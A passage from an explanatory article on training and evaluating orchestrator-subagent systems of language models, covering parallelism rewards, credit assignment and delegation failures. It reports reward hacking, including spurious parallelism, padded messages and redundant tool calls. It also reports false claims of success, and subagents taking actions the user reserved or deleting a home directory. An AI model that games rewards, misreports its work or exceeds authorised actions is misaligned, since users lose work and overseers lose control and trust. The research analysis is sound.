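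In spurious parallelism, the manager exploits a bonus in its own reward. The subagents can't be responsible, because they don't learn and receive no reward. In most of the earlier examples, by contrast, a worker satisfied its subgoals without helping with the task.

The published evidence doesn't show how often either failure occurred or how much each bonus helped. Zhang notes that the report doesn't disclose the schedule for reducing the weights or enough tests of individual parts for others to reproduce the method. The survey describes r_parallel as a reward for actual speed-up, whereas the technical report says it rewards creating subagents. Useless subagents would earn the bonus only under the technical report's description.

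The report's training curves show accuracy and parallelism rising together. Since the bonuses were shrinking, this suggests that the orchestrator had come to benefit from parallel work in other ways. But the training tasks and the way the system counted steps also favoured parallel work.

### Counting only the slowest subagent

PARL limits *critical steps*, which approximate how long the user has to wait. An episode consists of stages, and in each stage the orchestrator acts and may start a group of subagents. The total is:

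critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start four subagents and another to combine their answers. The subagents take 10, 12, 9 and 40 steps. The total is 2 + 40 = 42 critical steps, compared with 2 + 71 = 73 if the subagents worked one after another.

The orchestrator gains most by splitting the longest job. If two subagents can share the 40-step job equally, the total falls to 22 steps, while splitting the 9-step job does not reduce the total.

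This measure neither rewards nor penalises useless subagents. If the orchestrator adds ten subagents that each repeat 30 steps of work, the critical steps stay at 42 while the total work rises from 73 steps to 373. The measure also favours removing a check that slows the slowest subagent. The task reward discourages this only if the missing check leads to a worse result.

### How the swarm compares with a single agent

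Kimi Team compared the trained system with a single agent using the same model. BrowseComp tests research that takes many steps, WideSearch tests broad information gathering, and the third benchmark is the company's own:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Orchestrator with subagents |
|---|---:|---:|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| In-house Swarm Bench | 41.6 | 58.3 |

The orchestrator's lead on BrowseComp shrinks from 17.8 points to 3.5 when it is compared with a better single-agent baseline. In the original single-agent test, running out of context counted as a failure. When the agent could instead discard its history and continue, it scored 74.9. Much of the benefit of delegation on this benchmark may therefore come from giving each subagent a fresh, short history, though each figure comes from a single run.

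The two setups also allowed different amounts of work. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take 15 steps and each subagent up to 100, so every extra subagent increased the total number of steps allowed. Measuring what the training contributed would also require testing an orchestrator with the same tools but no PARL training.

Kimi Team reports that a single agent took 3 to 4.5 times as long as the system to reach a given score on WideSearch. Kimi's announcement gives the same range as a reduction in critical steps, then converts it into time. The two reductions are equal only if steps take about the same time in both setups.

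*SwarmBench*, an independent evaluation published in August 2026, measures how much work a model runs in parallel separately from how much time this saves. Kimi K2.5 ran the most work in parallel of all the models tested. But its speed-up, the time the same work would take in sequence divided by the actual time, was no greater than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly less in parallel. This is consistent with an orchestrator that learned to delegate somewhat more than is useful, although it doesn't show that the training bonuses were the cause.

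### How freezing changes the risks

Frozen subagents can't learn to do less work, pad their reports or falsely claim success to earn reward. Freezing them also makes the orchestrator's learning problem more stable, because the same instruction produces the same range of results throughout training, except when the designer replaces the subagents with larger ones.

But freezing the subagents also preserves their faults. Suppose a subagent sometimes reports that it has finished a search when it has checked only half the sources. The orchestrator can learn to ask for evidence or assign a second subagent to check. But if the finish bonus counts the subagents' own reports, the orchestrator also earns more reward for instructions that make them likely to report success. Training then selects those instructions, and this can happen without any subagent learning to deceive.

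The orchestrator also can't make up for a skill that all its subagents lack. In HIRO's tests, a fixed worker did well on a simple task but worse on harder ones that required new movements. This limitation may matter less for language models, which start with much broader abilities than those robots. But the orchestrator still learns to suit a particular set of subagents, so its instructions may no longer be the best if the designer later replaces them.

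### Other rewards for parallel work

Some training methods do not phase out the bonuses. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) trains a small model, ParaManager, to direct agents and tools. Its reward is the sum of terms for a correct answer, the right output format, diversity and efficiency. The diversity term includes a reward for parallel work, based on the number of calls per round.

A correct answer earns 1. If the format and diversity terms can also reach 1 each, a wrong answer with full scores on both earns 2, the same as a correct answer with the right format and no diversity. The orchestrator does best when it achieves all three, which earns 3 before the efficiency term. But on questions it can't answer, it can raise its reward by making more calls in parallel. This follows from the formula and isn't evidence that ParaManager learned to do so.

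The training method in *Parason* (August 2026) gives correctness more protection. It trains one model to reason along several branches at once, without separate subagents. Wrong answers start with a negative reward and correct ones with a positive reward. The model then gets incentives to use branches for dividing a problem into subtasks, which is meant to save time, and for attempting the same problem several times, which uses more text to improve accuracy.

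*Parason* also rewards the model for keeping the longest branch short relative to all the text it writes. A model can lower this ratio by dividing its work better, but also by padding the shorter branches with useless text. If the longest branch has 400 words out of 1,000, the ratio is 0.4. Adding 600 useless words to the other branches lowers it to 0.25, although the answer arrives no sooner. *Parason* caps this part of the reward, which limits how much the model can gain by padding.

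### Training both levels

Training the subagents as well lets them improve, but it brings back the credit assignment problem that PARL avoids. Many methods build on GRPO, which generates several attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, so GRPO reinforces the two successes and discourages the two failures.

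This comparison is too coarse for a team. If nine subagents do good work and the tenth returns a wrong date that spoils the answer, all ten get the same negative credit. Zhang describes M-GRPO as a hierarchical form of GRPO that combines rewards for individual agents with rewards for the whole team. MATPO instead trains one model as both manager and worker.

According to the survey, Dr. MAS found that ordinary GRPO becomes unstable with several agents, and addressed this by normalising rewards separately for each agent. If one agent usually earns 0.2 and another 0.8, a shared average of 0.5 makes nearly everything the first agent does look bad and nearly everything the second does look good. Comparing each agent with its own average shows which of its actions were better than usual.

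It isn't clear how well such methods work for large teams. Most academic experiments use about 100 steps or fewer, while Moonshot reports up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for K2.6, the successor to K2.5. At that scale, a group of eight attempts at one task, as GRPO might use, would take 32,000 steps. Zhang warns that credit assignment becomes harder as the number of decisions grows, so the academic results may overstate how well these methods work in larger systems. The survey also found no method that explicitly used reinforcement learning to teach a team when to stop.

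Rewarding more intermediate steps may not help. In the survey, methods with simple rewards, such as Puppeteer and Dr. MAS, typically reported larger gains over their own baselines than methods with many reward terms. This may be because extra terms give the agents more to exploit. Zhang treats this only as a hypothesis, because the methods used different baselines and tests.

### Failures seen in language-model teams

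Zhang lists five ways teams exploit their rewards, including spurious parallelism. All five have appeared in published work, and researchers have measured at least two of them directly, but the list does not include how often each one occurs.

One problem is that an agent can contribute little and still receive the shared reward, as in the earlier robot and game-playing teams. SHARP, one of the methods in the survey, addresses this with Shapley values, which credit each agent with the average amount it adds to the team's result over every order in which the agents could join. Suppose agent A would score 0.6 alone, and agent B adds nothing with or without A. A shared reward gives both agents 0.6, while Shapley values give A 0.6 and B nothing. The computation needed for exact values grows quickly with team size, because it covers every subset of the team, and a team of ten has 1,024 subsets.

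Agents make redundant tool calls when they earn reward for each successful call. If a call earns 0.1 and a correct answer earns 1, an agent that makes 15 calls and answers wrongly gets 1.5, more than the 1.3 it would get for a correct answer after three calls. MATPO and Agent Lightning make the tool reward depend on the result of the task, which removes the reward for useless calls in failed attempts. But if successful attempts still earn reward for every call, the agent can still gain from unnecessary calls, since a correct answer after 15 calls gets 2.5.

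Agents also pad their messages when a judge scores each one. This is a problem for delegation because the orchestrator has to read the messages, and a longer message isn't necessarily more useful.

The evidence on false reports of completion is weaker. Zhang names fabricated tool success as a risk of rewarding tool use, but it isn't one of the five listed failures. The risk is greatest when a subagent is still learning and its reward depends on a report that nobody checks. A subagent that skips a search and reports finding nothing then earns as much as one that searched properly and found nothing.

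Using another language model as the judge may not solve this. If the judge comes from the same family as the agents, both can drift in the same direction during training, so the judge's scores stop being informative. CriticLean trains its critic with Lean 4, a program that checks formal mathematics, instead of relying on another model's scores. Most subtasks an orchestrator delegates, such as searching the web or summarising documents, have no equivalent automatic check.

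## What these results show about delegation among language-model agents

Many of the failures in the robot and game experiments came from training a worker on subgoal reward, and these should disappear when subagents aren't trained that way. Other failures came from splitting a task between two decision-makers, which could happen in any hierarchy. Recent tests of orchestrators and subagents help to distinguish the two causes.

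### How subagents differ from learned workers

Goals written in words have meanings before any training starts, so they can't all come to mean the same thing, as they can when a learned goal space collapses. They can still be ambiguous. For example, "find out when the bridge opened" is unclear if the town has two bridges.

Subagents also start out competent. HIRO's worker had to learn to walk while its manager was learning to direct it, whereas a language model can usually search the web or edit a file on its first task. Its abilities then stay the same until the developer replaces or retrains it.

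Most subagents earn no reward for completing their brief. They follow it because earlier, more general training taught the model to follow instructions. Exceptions include Zhen and colleagues' system, which rewards the worker for each finished subtask.

Finally, a subagent can often infer the purpose of its brief from the wording. It could in principle also ask, but many systems give it no way to do so. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a framework for personal assistants, the orchestrator writes a prompt, and the subagent interprets it and returns only the result. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes subagents that cannot see the orchestrator's conversation and act only on the instructions, notes and files they are given. In Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), the lead agent waits for each group of subagents to finish and cannot redirect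 them while they work. This separation resembles Dayan and Hinton's information hiding, although its aim is to keep each model's context short.

### Feudal learning as a template for delegation

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, suggest feudal learning as a possible template for AI agents that learn to delegate to one another. They point out that the manager in FeUdal Networks learns which subgoals bring the most long-term value without mastering the worker's individual actions. They think this makes its delegation robust to the details of how the worker is built. Such a manager could also learn how to divide up tasks instead of following hand-written rules.

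Part of this claim holds for language models. *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) kept an orchestrator fixed and changed the software that ran its subagents, using tasks in a computer terminal. One type of agent solved 29 per cent of the tasks alone and 49 per cent as a subagent, and another solved 34 per cent alone and 44 per cent as a subagent. The orchestrator needed no information about how either type worked.

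A manager needs information about what its workers can do. HAC's manager had to get it by testing its subgoals, and HIRO needs access to the worker's policy to correct old records. An orchestrator doesn't have that access when another company runs the agent. FeUdal Networks doesn't show that a manager would work well with a new worker, because its manager and worker trained together.

Ruan and colleagues' results also suggest that choosing between subagents is hard. With Gemini 3 Flash as every subagent, their system correctly answered 80 per cent of the 165 questions in GAIA, a test of research and tool use. When the orchestrator could choose from several models, accuracy fell to 72 per cent. The average cost per question also fell, from $0.79 to $0.70, so part of the loss may have come from using cheaper models. Another language model then revised the orchestrator's instructions over five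 rounds, based on earlier results and costs. Accuracy rose to 75 per cent, a gain of only five questions, and the cost fell to $0.57.

*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of organising delegation on office and research tasks. The orchestrator delegated too rarely with general-purpose subagents and too often when it had to call a planner first. Subagents with named specialities, such as financial analysis, gave the best overall quality. This fits the idea that an orchestrator benefits from knowing what each subagent is good at, but the specialists also had different instructions and tools, and the comparison used only one model.

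Tomašev and colleagues say that AI delegators need good models of the abilities of those they delegate to, and that hierarchical reinforcement learning has no explicit mechanism for handling the failure of a lower-level policy. Their template therefore covers how to learn a decomposition but not how to assess a worker. This omission matters less when the subagents are fixed, as in Kimi's training, than in the open markets that Tomašev and colleagues envisage, where agents bid for tasks and a delegator may never have worked with the bidder.

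Some evidence suggests that models can learn to orchestrate. Ruan and colleagues trained a small model to imitate 2,000 examples of a stronger model's orchestration. With the same subagents, its GAIA accuracy rose from 57 to 68 per cent, though it also made 56 per cent more attempts and cost nearly twice as much. Because the model learned by imitation, the result doesn't show that an orchestrator could learn the skill from task reward, as a feudal manager does. Learning from reward would require some way to tell which brief caused a failure. Only one method in Zhang's survey, C3, explicitly estimates how much difference a single message made.

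### Completing the brief without completing the task

In learned hierarchies, reaching a subgoal is weak evidence of progress on the task. The same is true when a language-model subagent reaches its subgoal, even without a learned reward.

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, compared a single agent that could search the web with an orchestrator that could reach the web only through subagents. The orchestrator and its subagents used the same model as the single agent. Each question asked for several independent facts, such as the release years of five books, and each subagent saw only its own brief. Some of the facts dated from before the end of the models' training data and others from after it. These are the average accuracies over four models and four sets of questions:

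| Setup | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---:|---:|
| No web access | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent with web access | 77% | 75% |
| Orchestrator may delegate | 74% | 64% |
| Orchestrator must delegate | 77% | 66% |

Orchestrators repeatedly changed the question when they wrote the brief. When GPT-5 was asked for the release year of a 2026 novel called *The Night We Met*, it told a subagent to find the year of a song with the same title. The subagent correctly answered 2015. In the earlier four-outcome table for robots, this would count as a subgoal reached without progress.

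Such errors were most common with unfamiliar titles. When GPT-5 had to delegate and specified what kind of work a title was, it was right 93 per cent of the time for older books and 6 per cent for newer ones.

The brief caused the error in the song example. The subagents weren't learning from a reward for completing it, and a lack of search skill can't explain the error. GPT-5 got 91 per cent of the newer books right when it searched for itself and 60 per cent when it had to delegate, even though each subagent had its own search allowance. The effect varied between models. In six of eight comparisons, Qwen3-30B did better when it had to delegate than when it worked alone.

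Checking subagents' work more strictly would catch only some of these failures. Tomašev and colleagues propose delegating a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely, and otherwise splitting it further. But a song's release year is easy to verify, so this rule would allow the mistaken brief. *ScopeAct* (2026), a system that operates phone apps, uses two checks, and only the second can reveal that the subgoals themselves were wrong. The first tests whether each subgoal has met its condition for completion, such as the saved expense appearing on the screen. For the second, the system compares the state of the phone with the user's original instruction after the last subgoal, and sets further subgoals if anything is missing.

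A subagent can also pursue its role at the expense of the task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a verifier that gave too much weight to its goal of accepting only answers that were beyond doubt. The result resembles that of a recursively optimal worker, but the cause was the verifier's assigned role rather than a subgoal reward.

### What a subagent needs to be told

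A worker that isn't given the purpose of its subgoal can't detect that the subgoal is mistaken. The same applies to subagents, but telling a subagent the purpose helps only if it uses that information and can report a problem.

In Stojanovska and colleagues' test, the prompts listed titles without specifying that they were books. An agent that saw all five titles had a clue that they were books, while a subagent that received only one did not. Single agents also guessed wrong in their searches, but they still had the full request and their earlier results.

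A subagent may not question a mistaken brief even when it finds evidence of the mistake. For *The Calamity Club*, another 2026 novel, GPT-5 mistakenly asked a subagent for the year of a film. The subagent's search results pointed to the novel three times, but it didn't question the request. It guessed 1913, and the orchestrator accepted this answer. Tomašev and colleagues use the term *zone of indifference*, from the study of human organisations, for the range of instructions that an agent carries out without scrutiny. They argue that agents should be able to recognise an ambiguous request and challenge it.

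Subagents also sometimes fail to report problems to the orchestrator. When a website refused access to a page, single agents answered 73 per cent of the affected items correctly, compared with 54 per cent when the orchestrator had to delegate and 52 per cent when it could choose whether to delegate. In one case, a subagent did not report that the World Bank's site had blocked it, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Telling subagents to report such failures brought only limited gains.

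Giving subagents everything the orchestrator knows isn't a good solution either. Ruan and colleagues varied only the context that subagents received on 50 GAIA questions. Subagents got the instruction alone, the orchestrator's whole history, or a selection made by the orchestrator. The reported accuracies were 86, 84 and 96 per cent respectively. These don't match the paper's own results by difficulty level, which add up to 42, 42 and 46 correct answers, or 84, 84 and 92 per cent. Selected context did best on either count, but only by four to six questions.

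Ruan and colleagues attribute the failures without context to briefs that left out details from earlier steps, and the failures with the full history to irrelevant material. Shared context can also be out of date. Hu (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, studied subagents that inherited a conclusion their parent had since replaced. Some smaller models acted on the old conclusion even when the evidence they had contained the right answer. This weakness in the models' judgement appeared only because the orchestrator had shared too much.

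These experiments vary how much history a subagent receives, and the parent task is only one part of that history. A direct test would give subagents the same brief with and without a sentence explaining what the result is for.

A subagent with a precise brief can sometimes do without knowing the purpose of its task. In early versions of Anthropic's research system, the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic fixed this by prompting the lead agent to specify an objective, an output format, suitable tools and sources, and the boundaries of each task. Telling all three subagents the user's question might not have helped, because they still wouldn't have known how to divide it. This is the developer's own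 account of what worked, and it doesn't give separate measurements for each change.

### Whether knowing the purpose weakens obedience

A learned worker disobeys its manager when the task reward it can gain outweighs the subgoal reward it gives up. Telling a subagent the purpose of its brief doesn't add a reward, so it doesn't create this incentive to disobey unless the subagent is also trained on the team's result. The lesson therefore doesn't carry over to most current subagents, at least not for the same reason.

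If obedience means staying within the user's limits, the closest evidence suggests that hierarchies are less obedient. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 600 simulated office tasks in which the user asked for some preparation but reserved certain actions for later approval. For example, an agent might prepare a batch of payments without issuing any. Single agents, which saw the whole request, took reserved actions in 0.4 per cent of tasks, and networks of equal agents did so in 0.7 per cent. Hierarchies, in which supervisors restated the request for the agents that used the tools, did so in 11.7 per cent.

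A subagent that knows the user's limits should refuse an orchestrator's brief that breaks them, so this isn't a test of whether subagents obey their orchestrator. The conflict between brief and limits didn't arise in the robot experiments, because the worker received commands only from its manager.

In the experiments with shared context, the problem was too much deference. Hu's smaller models relied on what they had inherited instead of checking it. Stojanovska and colleagues also found an orchestrator that overruled a subagent's report that a novel came out in 2016, because the orchestrator recalled the year as 2022.

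### Limits on what happens along the way

A safe subgoal doesn't guarantee a safe route for language-model agents any more than it did for robots in the compounding example. In Xu and colleagues' tests, hierarchies completed all the required steps in 97.1 per cent of tasks, compared with about 85 per cent for single agents, but they also had the most violations. Someone who checked only whether the work was finished would therefore have chosen the hierarchy.

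Going from one level of supervisors to three raised completion by 4.6 percentage points, but the share of tasks with a reserved action rose from 2.7 to 19.8 per cent. The deeper hierarchies also had more agents and more handoffs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

Xu and colleagues' explanation is that the user's restriction gets lost as supervisors restate the task, usually at the first handoff. A language model judged whether the agent that used the tools had received the restriction intact. These are the results for each team, averaged over the four types of hierarchy:

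| Team | Restriction lost or weakened | Reserved action taken |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 1.2% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 1.7% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 1.0% |
| Sol directing Nano | 50.9% | 24.9% |

The explanation fits the last team best. Sol often left the restriction out of its briefs. Other copies of Sol rarely took the reserved actions anyway, but Nano often did. The mixed team was therefore worse than a team of only Sol or only Nano, and tests of each model alone would not have predicted this.

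Lost restrictions can't explain most of the violations in the Qwen and Gemini teams. According to the judge, their subagents nearly always received the restriction, but they took reserved actions about ten times as often as the restriction was lost. The judge missed about 17 per cent of the losses that human raters found in a sample, which is far too few to explain the difference. Another possible cause is that a supervisor repeats the restriction but still assigns the reserved action as a subtask.

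Xu and colleagues compared two defences that check each tool call before it takes effect. One checks the call against a policy drawn from the user's original request. The other checks it against a policy that the supervisors pass down, which each supervisor may narrow but not widen.

Checking against the original request reduced violations in every team and changed completion by at most 4.5 percentage points. The policy passed down the chain eliminated violations but blocked up to 54.5 per cent of the calls the task required. Supervisors couldn't foresee what the agents below would need, so they narrowed the permissions too far. Fixed cost allowances for robot subgoals can be too strict in the same way.

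Xu and colleagues also describe a real case from July 2026. A user asked an agent in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced this to an agent with full access to the file system, which the request had not authorised. A limit on which files the subagent could delete would have prevented the damage, whatever its brief said.

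### The case that the analogy misleads

None of these experiments trained subagents on a reward for completing their briefs, but the failures still happened. A designer guided by the robot results might look for subagents that exploit their subgoals and overlook an orchestrator that asks for the wrong thing. The remedies also differ, because changing a reward formula or relabelling old experience does not fix a vague instruction, but the orchestrator can rewrite it.

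Human organisations may offer a better comparison. Tomašev and colleagues discuss the *authority gradient*, a term from aviation for large differences in experience or authority that hinder communication. A senior person may overestimate what a junior one knows and leave out necessary details, and the junior person may hesitate to object. Both problems resemble the failures of briefs above, but neither could arise in Dayan and Hinton's maze, because the instruction "west" was exact and the worker could not reply.

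In Nachum and colleagues' tests, hierarchy helped mainly because the agent explored better during training, whereas language-model subagents help largely by adding capacity. On Anthropic's internal research test, Claude Opus 4 directing Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2 per cent better than Opus 4 alone. But multi-agent systems used about 15 times as much text as ordinary chats, and in Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, the amount of text used accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in performance.

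A single language model is also a much stronger baseline than the flat agents in many robot experiments, which made almost no progress. Ding and colleagues judged that 77 of their 166 tasks didn't need delegation at all. Delegating improved success and speed for most of the open-weight models they tested, at extra cost, but it raised costs and worsened results for the closed models. All the models ran in software based on Moonshot AI's own coding tool, which may have suited some of them better than others.

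These objections are convincing for systems that rely on prompts, but weaker once designers train the manager or the worker on subgoals, as with Kimi's bonus for finished subtasks or Zhen and colleagues' worker reward.

Outsiders often can't tell which kind of system they have, because developers don't always disclose whether they trained the coordination. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by giving subagents the same briefs before and after training them on a reward for completion. If the trained subagents completed more briefs but the results of the whole task didn't improve, the learned reward would be the cause, as in the robot hierarchies.
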